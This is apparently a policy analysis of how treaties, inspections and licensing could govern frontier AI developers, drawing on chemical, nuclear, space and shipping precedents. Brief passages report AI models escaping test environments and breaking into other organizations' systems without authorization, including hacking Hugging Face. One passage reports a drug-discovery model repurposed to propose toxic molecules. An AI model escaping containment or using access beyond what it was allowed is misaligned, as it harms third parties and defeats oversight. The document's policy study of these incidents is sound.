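Members have not filled the gap since. In 2022 they set up a working group to examine ways of strengthening the convention, and its topics include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's August 2026 session ended with a brief procedural report and one session left, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

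### Resolution 1540

In April 2004, two months after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It ordered every state to outlaw the making, possession and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by "non-state actors," meaning people and organizations that do not act under a state's lawful authority. States must also keep track of dangerous materials, guard them and control their export. The council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, so even governments that had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to pass these laws.

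Private groups were a danger. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The US Senate stated in 1997 that the Chemical Weapons Convention would not have prevented that attack.

The resolution's record is mixed. More than 180 governments have sent at least one report to the committee that monitors it, and many have passed new laws. But the committee cannot punish a state that does nothing, and passing a law does not prove that a state enforces it. The chemical figures are a rough measure of compliance, since the resolution and Article VII both call for criminal laws against chemical weapons. More than twenty years after the resolution, 62 members of the chemical convention have incomplete laws, have none or have not reported any. Part of the reason may be a lack of lawyers and money. The OPCW and other bodies still run workshops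 to help governments draft laws.

A similar resolution on frontier AI would immediately close much of the legal gap, and companies could not move to a country whose government had no duty under it. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so the Security Council could not impose an AI rule on either of them. A resolution would be more useful for extending an existing deal between the two to all other countries.

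The existing resolution may already apply to AI in limited cases. It requires states to outlaw assistance to non-state actors who seek these weapons, and to control technology on their own export lists that could help to design or produce them. It would cover a company that knowingly helped a terrorist group make a nerve agent, but probably not one that sold a general-purpose model to the public and unknowingly had a terrorist among its users.

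### The chemical inspectors and the AI companies

AI also matters to the chemical convention because it can help people design weapons. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of expert advisers, recounts an experiment with a commercial drug-discovery model. Researchers changed its settings to make it propose poisonous molecules, and it generated tens of thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. The model only designed the molecules, and making one is often harder. The advisers worry that automated laboratories that take orders online will make that step easier too. A customer of such a laboratory might never make the purchases of ingredients or equipment that authorities have traditionally watched for.

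The advisers addressed all 16 of their recommendations to the OPCW and its members. They want the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, and to try to raise those companies' awareness of the risks. They suggest that vendors could check who their users are, block requests for banned chemicals and test models for dangerous abilities before release. They also want national authorities to have a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of questions to a chemical design tool. However, it is the companies that see those questions, and none of the recommendations would require them to report what they see.

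*The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised for specialists in chemical and other weapons to work on the misuse of their models. Their work closely resembles that of international inspectors, but they answer only to their employers. The OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results or consult the organization before it releases a model. Sofi proposes requiring companies to submit such tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

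Sofi is right about the gap, but the OPCW has no direct power over chemical companies either. A British plant admits OPCW inspectors because British law requires it. No comparable national law exists for AI, and no treaty requires countries to pass one. California and the European Union already require some developers to publish how they manage risks, which is much less than Sofi wants.

The Chemical Weapons Convention might give a government some basis for requiring AI companies to report attempts to design a nerve agent. Members promise not to help anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons, and they must take the measures necessary to keep toxic chemicals in peaceful use. Other members could not easily insist that a government impose such a requirement, because the duties to declare and to admit inspectors apply to chemicals and the places that handle them, and do not mention software.

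Contact between AI companies and the OPCW is voluntary for now. IBM and Google DeepMind took part in an OPCW expert meeting in April 2024, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025). The OPCW has since created a post for an AI adviser, which Germany's deputy representative welcomed in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026). The OPCW's annual workshop in Seoul was about AI for the first time in 2026, according to *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (Indian Chemical News, 2026).

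### What AI companies would have to declare

Nobody has yet had to write an implementing law for an AI treaty, but the chemical system suggests what one would have to cover. Companies would probably need to declare:

- data centers above an agreed size, with their owners, locations and chips;
- training runs above an agreed size, both planned and finished, and the compute each one used;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including tests of models they have not released;
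- every site that stores a copy of the weights of a covered model, and every transfer of those weights to another country;
- serious incidents, such as a theft of weights.

The list has to include unreleased models because companies may first find the most dangerous abilities in them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with cryptography in 2026. Yearly declarations would also be too slow. Under the chemical convention, the OPCW may not learn of an activity in January until the end of March the following year, and by then a company could have trained a model, released it and replaced it. Large training runs would have to be declared before they started.

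Setting a size threshold for AI would be harder than setting the chemical convention's threshold of 200 tonnes. A given quantity of a chemical is as dangerous today as it was in 1997, but better software lets companies train an equally capable model with fewer chips each year. A threshold written into an AI treaty would soon be too high. The chemical convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists, and the AI treaty would need a faster one.

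Many developers rent their computers, which would help inspectors. In the A-B-C case, the company from State A and the owner of the data center in State B would each file a declaration with their own government, and an inspectorate could compare the two. A data center running 10,000 chips for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If the company declares 5 million for training and 1.5 million for serving customers, and the owner records 0.2 million of idle time, someone would have to explain the missing 0.5 million.

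Inspectors use the same arithmetic for nuclear material and chemicals, but the evidence is weaker for computing use. A chemical plant cannot turn half a tonne of ingredients into a tonne of product, but an AI company could label a secret training run as customer use and the total would still balance.

### What inspectors would need to see

Wasil and colleagues expect that checking an AI agreement may require access to data centers and code. Besides counting the chips, inspectors would need records of the jobs the chips had run. Traces of what a chemical plant made may remain in its pipes and waste for a long time, but an employee can delete a computer record in seconds. Five days' notice would therefore be far too long unless the data center kept its records in a form that nobody could alter. Wasil and colleagues also mention hardware that would automatically alert an international authority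 if it detected unauthorized code, though this would need specially designed chips.

Finally, the inspectors would have to test the model. They could send it questions and read the answers while the weights stayed on the company's computers. To stop the company from presenting a weaker model, they could take a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. They could also pick a part of the training at random and watch the company's staff rerun it. This version of managed access, adapted to software, could confirm quite a lot, but it would be less reliable for discovering what a skilled user could do with the model. An inspector with limited time and no access to the weights may miss an ability that a determined user would find.

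The small number of companies makes inspection easier. The OPCW spreads its inspectors over thousands of plants, while an AI inspectorate might have a few dozen important sites. It could station inspectors permanently at each one, as the United States did at the missile factory in Votkinsk.

### Why AI secrets are harder to protect

Inspectors usually don't need to learn a chemical company's secrets to find out whether its plant makes nerve agents or diverts the ingredients for them. Competitors want details of the company's catalysts, costs and customers, and covering the right piece of equipment can protect such secrets without obstructing the inspection.

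An inspector at an AI company might need to know how much compute a training run used, what data went into it and what the unreleased model can do, all of which a competitor would pay to learn. If Congress copied the list of protected information from the chemical weapons act, the ban on inspecting research data alone could keep inspectors away from most of what they had come to see.

AI secrets are also easier to carry away. A better training method may fit into a few sentences, and stolen weights, unlike Khan's centrifuge designs, can be used without building a factory. In this respect AI companies are more like the biotechnology companies that feared swab sampling than like Dow or DuPont, so they might object to inspection as strongly as the biotechnology companies did.

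Under the US Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*, people can sue the United States over an OPCW inspector's actions, and the government may not claim immunity. If the government made a similar promise to an AI company, a leak could expose taxpayers to a claim for many billions of dollars. Without that promise, the company would have a strong reason to fight every warrant.

AI companies could still decide that a treaty is worth the trouble, as the chemical industry did. If a treaty barred members from selling advanced chips to non-members or buying AI services from them, companies would have the same kind of reason to want their government to join. Companies that say they would slow down if their competitors did would also gain an assurance they cannot get on their own. The drug companies had neither incentive in 2001.

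Governments have secrets at stake as well. Washington would worry more about an inspector who reported to Chinese intelligence than about one who might take a job with a competitor, and Beijing would have the same fear about American intelligence. The British government can reject individual OPCW inspectors, and the United States and China would surely demand the same right. They could also let national officials see everything and limit international inspectors to a summary and a few spot checks. That would protect the companies much better, but China would have to trust American officials about American companies, and vice versa.

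## Licensing, and the rules AI companies are under today

A government could vouch for an AI company more convincingly if the company needed a license to operate. A license is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The authority that grants it can attach conditions and can withdraw it. Nuclear plants, banks and airlines need licenses, as do most British users of Schedule 1 chemicals.

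Several weaker arrangements resemble a license. Under a registration rule, a company puts its name and details on an official list. Under a notification rule, it tells the authority about a particular event, such as a large training run. Both rules are legally binding, but the company can go ahead without waiting for approval. Certification is a finding, often by a private body, that a product or organization meets a standard. Some companies seek a certificate to reassure customers, and others because a licensing authority requires one. A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law requires.

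A country has a licensing system, whatever its official name, if an authority can refuse a project beforehand and a company that ignores the refusal breaks the law. If a company only has to report, an official who wants to stop a project must first discover it, understand it and build a case against it. If the company needs a license, it must satisfy the official before it starts, which gives it a strong reason to hand over its test results. Licensing therefore closes much of the legal gap and narrows the knowledge gap. It does little to restrain a government that wants its companies to race ahead, since that government can grant every application.

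### Private companies in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how a treaty can require licensing. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies, which were already building communications satellites. The compromise allowed companies to operate in space if a government took responsibility for them. Article VI makes each party responsible for its "national activities in outer space," whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by "the appropriate State Party."

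This is much stricter than due diligence. On the usual reading, a government is responsible when its company breaks the treaty's rules, even if the government took reasonable care. Issuing a license is also not enough, because the government must keep supervising the satellite after launch.

Governments have a financial motive too. The treaty and a 1972 convention make the "launching state" liable for damage. This can be the state that launches an object, arranges the launch, or has its territory or launch site used. For damage on the ground, the victim's government does not have to prove fault. In 1978, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. The same rule covers private satellites, which is one reason the United States makes launch companies carry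 insurance.

The treaty leaves the details to each country and never defines the "appropriate" state. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' radio use. Swarm Technologies, a small Californian company, tested this arrangement in 2018.

Swarm wanted a network of tiny satellites to relay data from equipment in remote places. Its first four measured about 10 by 10 by 3 centimeters. The FCC refused to authorize them in December 2017 because it doubted that the American tracking network could reliably track objects so small, which would make collisions harder to avoid. An Indian rocket carried them into orbit the next month anyway, after a Seattle company arranged space for them on board. Swarm then exchanged signals with them from the United States, also without permission.

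When the FCC found out, it suspended its approval for Swarm's next launch. In December 2018 Swarm settled the case for $900,000 and agreed to closer supervision, including reports to the FCC before later launches. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly doubted the sum would deter anyone but thought the bad publicity would.

The refusal did not stop the launch, because the FCC had no authority over the Indian launch site and nobody involved in the launch stopped it for lack of a license. But the FCC still had power over Swarm, an American company with American ground stations, whose business depended on permission for many more satellites. The FCC approved 150 of them in 2019, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021. The threat of another refusal probably mattered more to Swarm than the fine did, but it would matter much less to a company that needed to break the rule only once.

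The United States could also answer any complaint that it had neglected its supervision, since it had required permission, refused it and punished the company. It would still have had to pay if a satellite had fallen on someone's house. A similar rule in the A-B-C case would make State A responsible for what its company trained in State B. It would help if data center operators in State B also had to check for State A's license before renting out large numbers of chips, because a training run in a rented building abroad is easier to hide than a rocket launch, and State A might never learn of it.

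### What a license for frontier AI would look like

Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of ability and could revoke those licenses. Legislators who took up the idea would first have to decide which systems need a license.

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply in advance. For an ordinary language model, a rough formula is:

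Training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. Reaching California's threshold would take 69 million hours on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 29 days on 100,000 such chips. A company knows the approximate number of operations before training begins, so no company crosses the threshold by accident.

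Compute is only a proxy for danger, and better software would soon make a fixed licensing threshold too high, just as it would a threshold for treaty declarations. Developers can also gain capability without crossing the threshold by training a small model on a larger model's answers or letting a finished model work longer on each problem. But a threshold that fell quickly would start to cover universities and small firms.

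A capability trigger would apply to a model that can do something specific, such as guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. This is much closer to what governments worry about. But developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have built it, so a capability trigger works better for requiring permission to release a model than to train one.

Legislators could also use a company's size, measured by revenue or spending, to decide who needs a license. Accountants can check this easily, and it spares start-ups the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small company with a very capable model. DeepSeek had only a few hundred employees when its models startled the American industry in January 2025. A sensible law would probably use compute to decide who must apply for a license and capability tests to decide what applicants may do next.

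An AI license could be required in stages, before a large training run, before the company's own staff use the model widely, and before release. Drug companies similarly need permission before they test a new drug on people and again before they sell it. The incidents of 2026 are a good argument for starting early, because a license required only for release would have come too late for all of them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their own models got beyond the test environment.

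A license could require the company to undergo outside tests, protect its model weights against theft, keep secure records of what its chips have run, report accidents promptly, and admit foreign inspectors. If the parties to a treaty later agreed on a stricter limit, a regulator with broad enough powers could add it to existing licenses without waiting for the legislature.

Withdrawing a license works well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the company can switch it off, but it does nothing about weights the company has already published. Even where withdrawal would work, officials may hesitate to use it against a company whose model runs hospital records and bank help lines. They would also need smaller sanctions, such as a cap on new customers or a ban on the next training run.

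The case for licensing is that some harm can't be undone, so a fine or a lawsuit would come too late. Companies are also poor judges of risks that fall mostly on other people. If outside tests delay a harmless model by two months, the loss is real but limited.

Opponents fear that big companies would capture the system. An expensive license keeps out competitors, and officials who rely on the industry for expertise may come to share its views. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly which routes, approved none of the 79 applications it received to start major airlines between 1950 and 1974. But the board's task was to judge whether the market needed another airline. After Congress ended that control in 1978, new airlines soon appeared, even though they still needed separate safety licenses. An AI regulator should have no power to consider whether a new company would hurt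 existing ones. Keeping the regulator from depending on existing companies' staff and tests would be harder.

The other common objection to licensing is that it is slow. American regulators usually take most of a year to review a new drug, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. A law could set a deadline after which approval is automatic, but an overworked regulator would then let through the models it understood least. The regulator might do better to license the company and its safety procedures, and review individual models only when they cross a new threshold. That is faster, but it relies more on the company to report when a model has crossed one.

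### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models and publish a summary of their training data. If a model passes the compute threshold, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk." Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

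Companies don't need the Commission's approval, so this is notification rather than licensing. But the Commission's powers resemble those a regulator has after granting a license. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one, and the act set August 2026 as the date it could begin imposing fines. The act exempts military and national security uses. Its duties mostly depend on a model being on the market, so the act is less useful against dangers inside a laboratory.

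California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does more about unreleased models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California can fine a company for breaking its plan, so the commitments in it are legally binding. But the company writes the plan itself and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

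New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's first version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York is setting up an office to oversee AI companies and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

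The US Congress has passed no equivalent. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 President Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The next Congress may be different. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has asked it to create a separate AI regulator.

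American companies already face something like a license in the unpublished federal framework for approving models. Unlike with an ordinary license, a company cannot look up the criteria in a statute, and a new administration could drop the framework. A treaty partner could not rely on these controls, however strict, because they might disappear after an election.

Ordinary liability law also constrains AI companies a little. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI under California's computer crime law, after its models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." Such cases may make companies more careful, but companies still decide whether to train or release a model.

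China comes closest to licensing by law, although it calls the procedure a filing. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the mainland public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if its service could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for approval. Under a technical standard, they should test their models with thousands of questions, and a model should refuse at least 95 percent of those it ought not to answer. Much of this testing concerns political speech. The rules exempt research and services not offered to the mainland public, so a laboratory can train a very dangerous model for its own use without filing. China has officials who are used to refusing AI companies approval, but it would need to give them different tests and involve them earlier.

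| Rules | Who is covered | Is permission needed first? | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No | Up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
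| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Roughly the same large developers | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's 2023 rules | Companies that offer generative AI to the mainland public | In practice, for services that could influence opinion | Suspension of the service |

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a frontier model. A treaty that required such permission would need new legislation almost everywhere, but its administration could build on existing oversight. European officials already receive notices about large models, California officials receive risk summaries, and Chinese officials review services before public release.

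### A treaty with a choice about companies

In one existing AI treaty, governments had to decide what to do about private companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cover national defense.

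The treaty's rules on matters such as transparency, oversight and remedies apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, each party can either apply the same rules to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare its choice when it joins and may change it later. The EU intends to use its AI Act to cover private companies. A government that dislikes regulation could choose the second option and point to guidance or voluntary standards.

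The choice helped keep the United States in the negotiations, but it allows two parties to have different obligations for identical companies. This may be tolerable in a human rights treaty, because a government that protects its own citizens gains something even if its neighbor does less. In arms control, however, a government accepts limits mainly in exchange for limits on the other side. If the United States could choose "other appropriate measures" for OpenAI, China would have little reason to choose anything stricter for DeepSeek.

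The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the start of 2026, it had too few ratifications to be in force. The Biden administration signed it for the United States but never sent it to the Senate, and China has not signed. Even if the convention does take effect, it is poorly suited to controlling frontier AI.

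### Promises without a law

A treaty might not need licenses if companies reliably kept voluntary promises. Several events in 2026 test whether they do. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Mascellino calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

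The accord is under 400 words long. Each company promises to place internal controls on its models, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems, and to have a team check that the controls work. It also promises to have an independent outside auditor and a committee of independent board members to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding." New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework." In the same article, French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke the promises, though he also thought companies could not simply ignore such codes.

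In early December the White House and the six companies added dates to the companies' pledges. By the end of the year, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the pledges as still voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Stan's description is more accurate, since the companies' deadlines carry no legal duty or penalty.

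The dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. If the audits are good, they could also train people whom a licensing authority would later need. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and no government has a right to the results, so the commitment does little about the knowledge gap. It also leaves out every Chinese company. Just over a week before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models, New Vision reports. The United States and China did not join them.

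The Dumfries House Principles, released on December 4, are less demanding. They grew out of a September meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders at a Scottish country house. Under the ten principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). This wording is too broad for an inspector to check a company against. The publisher's announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), disclaims any aim "to prescribe a regulatory system." It is also unclear who has promised what, because LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while the foundation names companies whose staff contributed.

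Anthropic's promise to pause was far more specific. From 2023 its safety policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if their dangerous abilities exceeded what its protections could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would determine the pace of development. This may well be true, and it is the best argument for a rule that covers everyone. But the change also shows the weakness of relying on a company's own policy. Anthropic could drop its most demanding promise when competition made it hard to keep, whereas under a license with the same condition it would have had to persuade a regulator.

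Companies sometimes pause on their own. A week after publishing *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment. A company gives up much less by pausing briefly to repair its own security than by pausing indefinitely and letting competitors get ahead.

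A joint pause would solve that problem, but it may be illegal. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies made an unlawful agreement that will reduce the value of their subscriptions. They also cite as evidence a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

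American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, and leaders who express similar opinions in public on the same day have not necessarily made one. Asking the government for a law is generally lawful, even when competitors do it together. The suit may therefore fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks about dates, thresholds and checks that a real joint pause would need.

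Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. A waiver would only allow them to talk, and any of them could still refuse to slow down, or agree and later change its mind. With a license, each company would owe its duty to the regulator and would not have to reach an agreement with its competitors. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

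## Which state can regulate a company that works in several

A state's license controls a company only if the state has jurisdiction over it, meaning the authority to regulate it. Swarm had its satellites launched from India after American officials refused permission. An AI company has more countries to choose from, because many have data centers for rent. International law leaves states fairly free to make rules about foreign companies, but it gives them almost no right to enforce those rules abroad.

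### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state can regulate anyone's activities on its territory. It can also regulate its nationals abroad, and companies have a nationality too. In the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, the ICJ treated a company that supplied electricity in Spain as Canadian because it was incorporated in Canada, although Belgians apparently owned most of the shares.

Many states also claim authority over foreign conduct that causes serious harm at home. American courts have applied antitrust law to foreign cartels on this basis since 1945. Governments still disagree about how direct and serious the harm must be. The EU AI Act has a stronger legal basis because it covers companies that put models on the EU market, which is partly conduct inside the EU.

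A shipping case shows both a state's freedom to make rules and the limit on enforcing them. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could do this because the harm had occurred on a Turkish ship. It also said that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could therefore try the officer once he had come ashore in Turkey, but it could not have sent police to France to arrest him.

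To enforce a rule against a foreign company, a government needs the company to have something inside the country, such as an office, a bank account, staff or paying customers. Otherwise, the government has to ask another government for help.

### The A-B-C case, layer by layer

Suppose the company in the A-B-C case sets up a subsidiary in State B to rent the data center, and the chips come from a fourth country, State D.

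| Layer | States with a claim to make rules | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | A, its home state | A, through the directors, offices and bank accounts |
| Subsidiary | B, where it is incorporated; A may also claim authority through the parent | B directly; A by putting pressure on the parent |
| Data center | B | B |
| Chips | B, where they are; D may claim that its export rules still apply | B; D by refusing to supply more |
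| Model weights | A and B, where the copies are; A also because its company owns them | Each state for the copies on its own soil |
| Remote users | The state where each user is; C, where the harm occurs | The user's own state; C if it can get hold of the user |

At least one state has the right to regulate each of these layers. Even a data center on a ship in mid-ocean falls under the authority of the country whose flag the ship flies. But the states with a suitable law may not be the ones with the power to enforce it. Suppose B has no AI law, A's law applies only within its borders, and C makes it a crime to train a model without safety tests if someone then uses it to kill people in C. If the company has no staff, money or customers in C, C's courts can convict it but have no way to collect a fine.

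In other cases, two states give the same company opposite orders. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, describes how this happened to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The European Commission was investigating whether Nuctech had received unfair subsidies, and asked its European subsidiaries for their employees' emails, which were on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission holds that a European company chooses where to store its files and cannot withhold them because of where they are. In May 2026 China's justice ministry declared the request improper and forbade anyone to comply with it.

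Neither legal system excuses a company for obeying the other, so Nuctech's subsidiaries had to break one law or get an exemption from China. The Commission can fine them or count the missing emails against them. China can punish those who hand the emails over, though Mei considers this largely symbolic against European entities with no assets in China. China issued a similar order in August over an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026). Both orders rest on an April decree that, according to the regulatory news service RegFollower, also lets China assert jurisdiction over activities abroad that have an "appropriate connection" to the country.

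An AI regulator could easily end up in the Commission's position. If State C ordered the company's local sales office to hand over safety tests stored on a server in State A, State A could forbid the company to comply. A treaty could prevent that by obliging each party to let its companies answer certain requests from the other parties. Without such a clause, a company might welcome the conflict as a reason to disclose nothing.

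### Published weights

Openly released weights are the hardest case because publication quickly increases the number of governments that have to act. Before publication, the company's home state can usually stop the release by itself, since it has authority over the company and probably over a computer that holds the weights. Afterwards, each state can regulate only the copies and users on its own territory. It can order websites and cloud companies there to remove the model, but this does little about copies on private machines or in countries that permit them.

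Export controls are badly suited to this problem. In January 2025 the United States introduced a control on closed model weights, which a company keeps to itself (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The Trump administration soon said it would not enforce the wider rule that contained this control. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the administration formally removed the control in November 2026.

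China proposed its own controls in October 2026. The journalist 荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The restriction would apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and has more than two trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and ranks in the top ten, but it would be exempt because DeepSeek has published the whole model and the draft excludes technology that is already public.

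Exempting published models makes sense for an export control, since nothing is gained by licensing the export of a file that foreigners already have. In a safety treaty the exemption would be perverse, because a company would need a license if it kept a dangerous model on its own computers but not if it had already given the model to everybody. A treaty would have to require permission to publish. China's draft might offer a starting point, because it provides simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But one developer in a country outside the treaty could still publish a comparable model, and the parties could then enforce little except rules on its use.

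### Would companies move to lax states?

Shipowners have long been able to choose their regulator. Every merchant ship has a flag state, which sets and enforces safety rules on board, and some countries, known as flags of convenience, accept almost any owner who pays the fee. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have registered more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity, though most of the owners are elsewhere. A company in Virginia runs Liberia's register. The law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between ship and flag but has never defined the term.

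The dangers became obvious in 1978, when the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign-flagged ships in their ports. Inspectors can hold a ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban one that keeps failing. They also rank flags by their ships' records and inspect ships from low-ranked flags more often. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now rank well. Their registers still offer low taxes and simple procedures, but they lose customers if their ships keep getting detained.

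This pressure works only on ships that need those ports. Hundreds of aging tankers now carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil outside the normal system, many under obscure or false flags, and they avoid ports where strict inspectors might board them.

An AI company can change its place of incorporation nearly as easily as a ship can change its flag, but the rest of the company is much harder to move. A frontier developer needs thousands of staff with scarce skills, billions of dollars from investors and a data center that may use as much electricity as a city. Its customers also make it hard to leave a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to.

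Access to chips may be the strongest tie between a developer and its home state. Under the American rule of November 2026, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in the United States. A qualifying American developer can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a license if it reports the shipment, but it would lose the exclusion if it became a Malaysian company.

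Home states can also use their legal powers against a company that tries to leave. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated. This let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China, although both had been based in Singapore, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). In April China ordered the parties to undo the sale. By August Manus was separating from Meta, according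 to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

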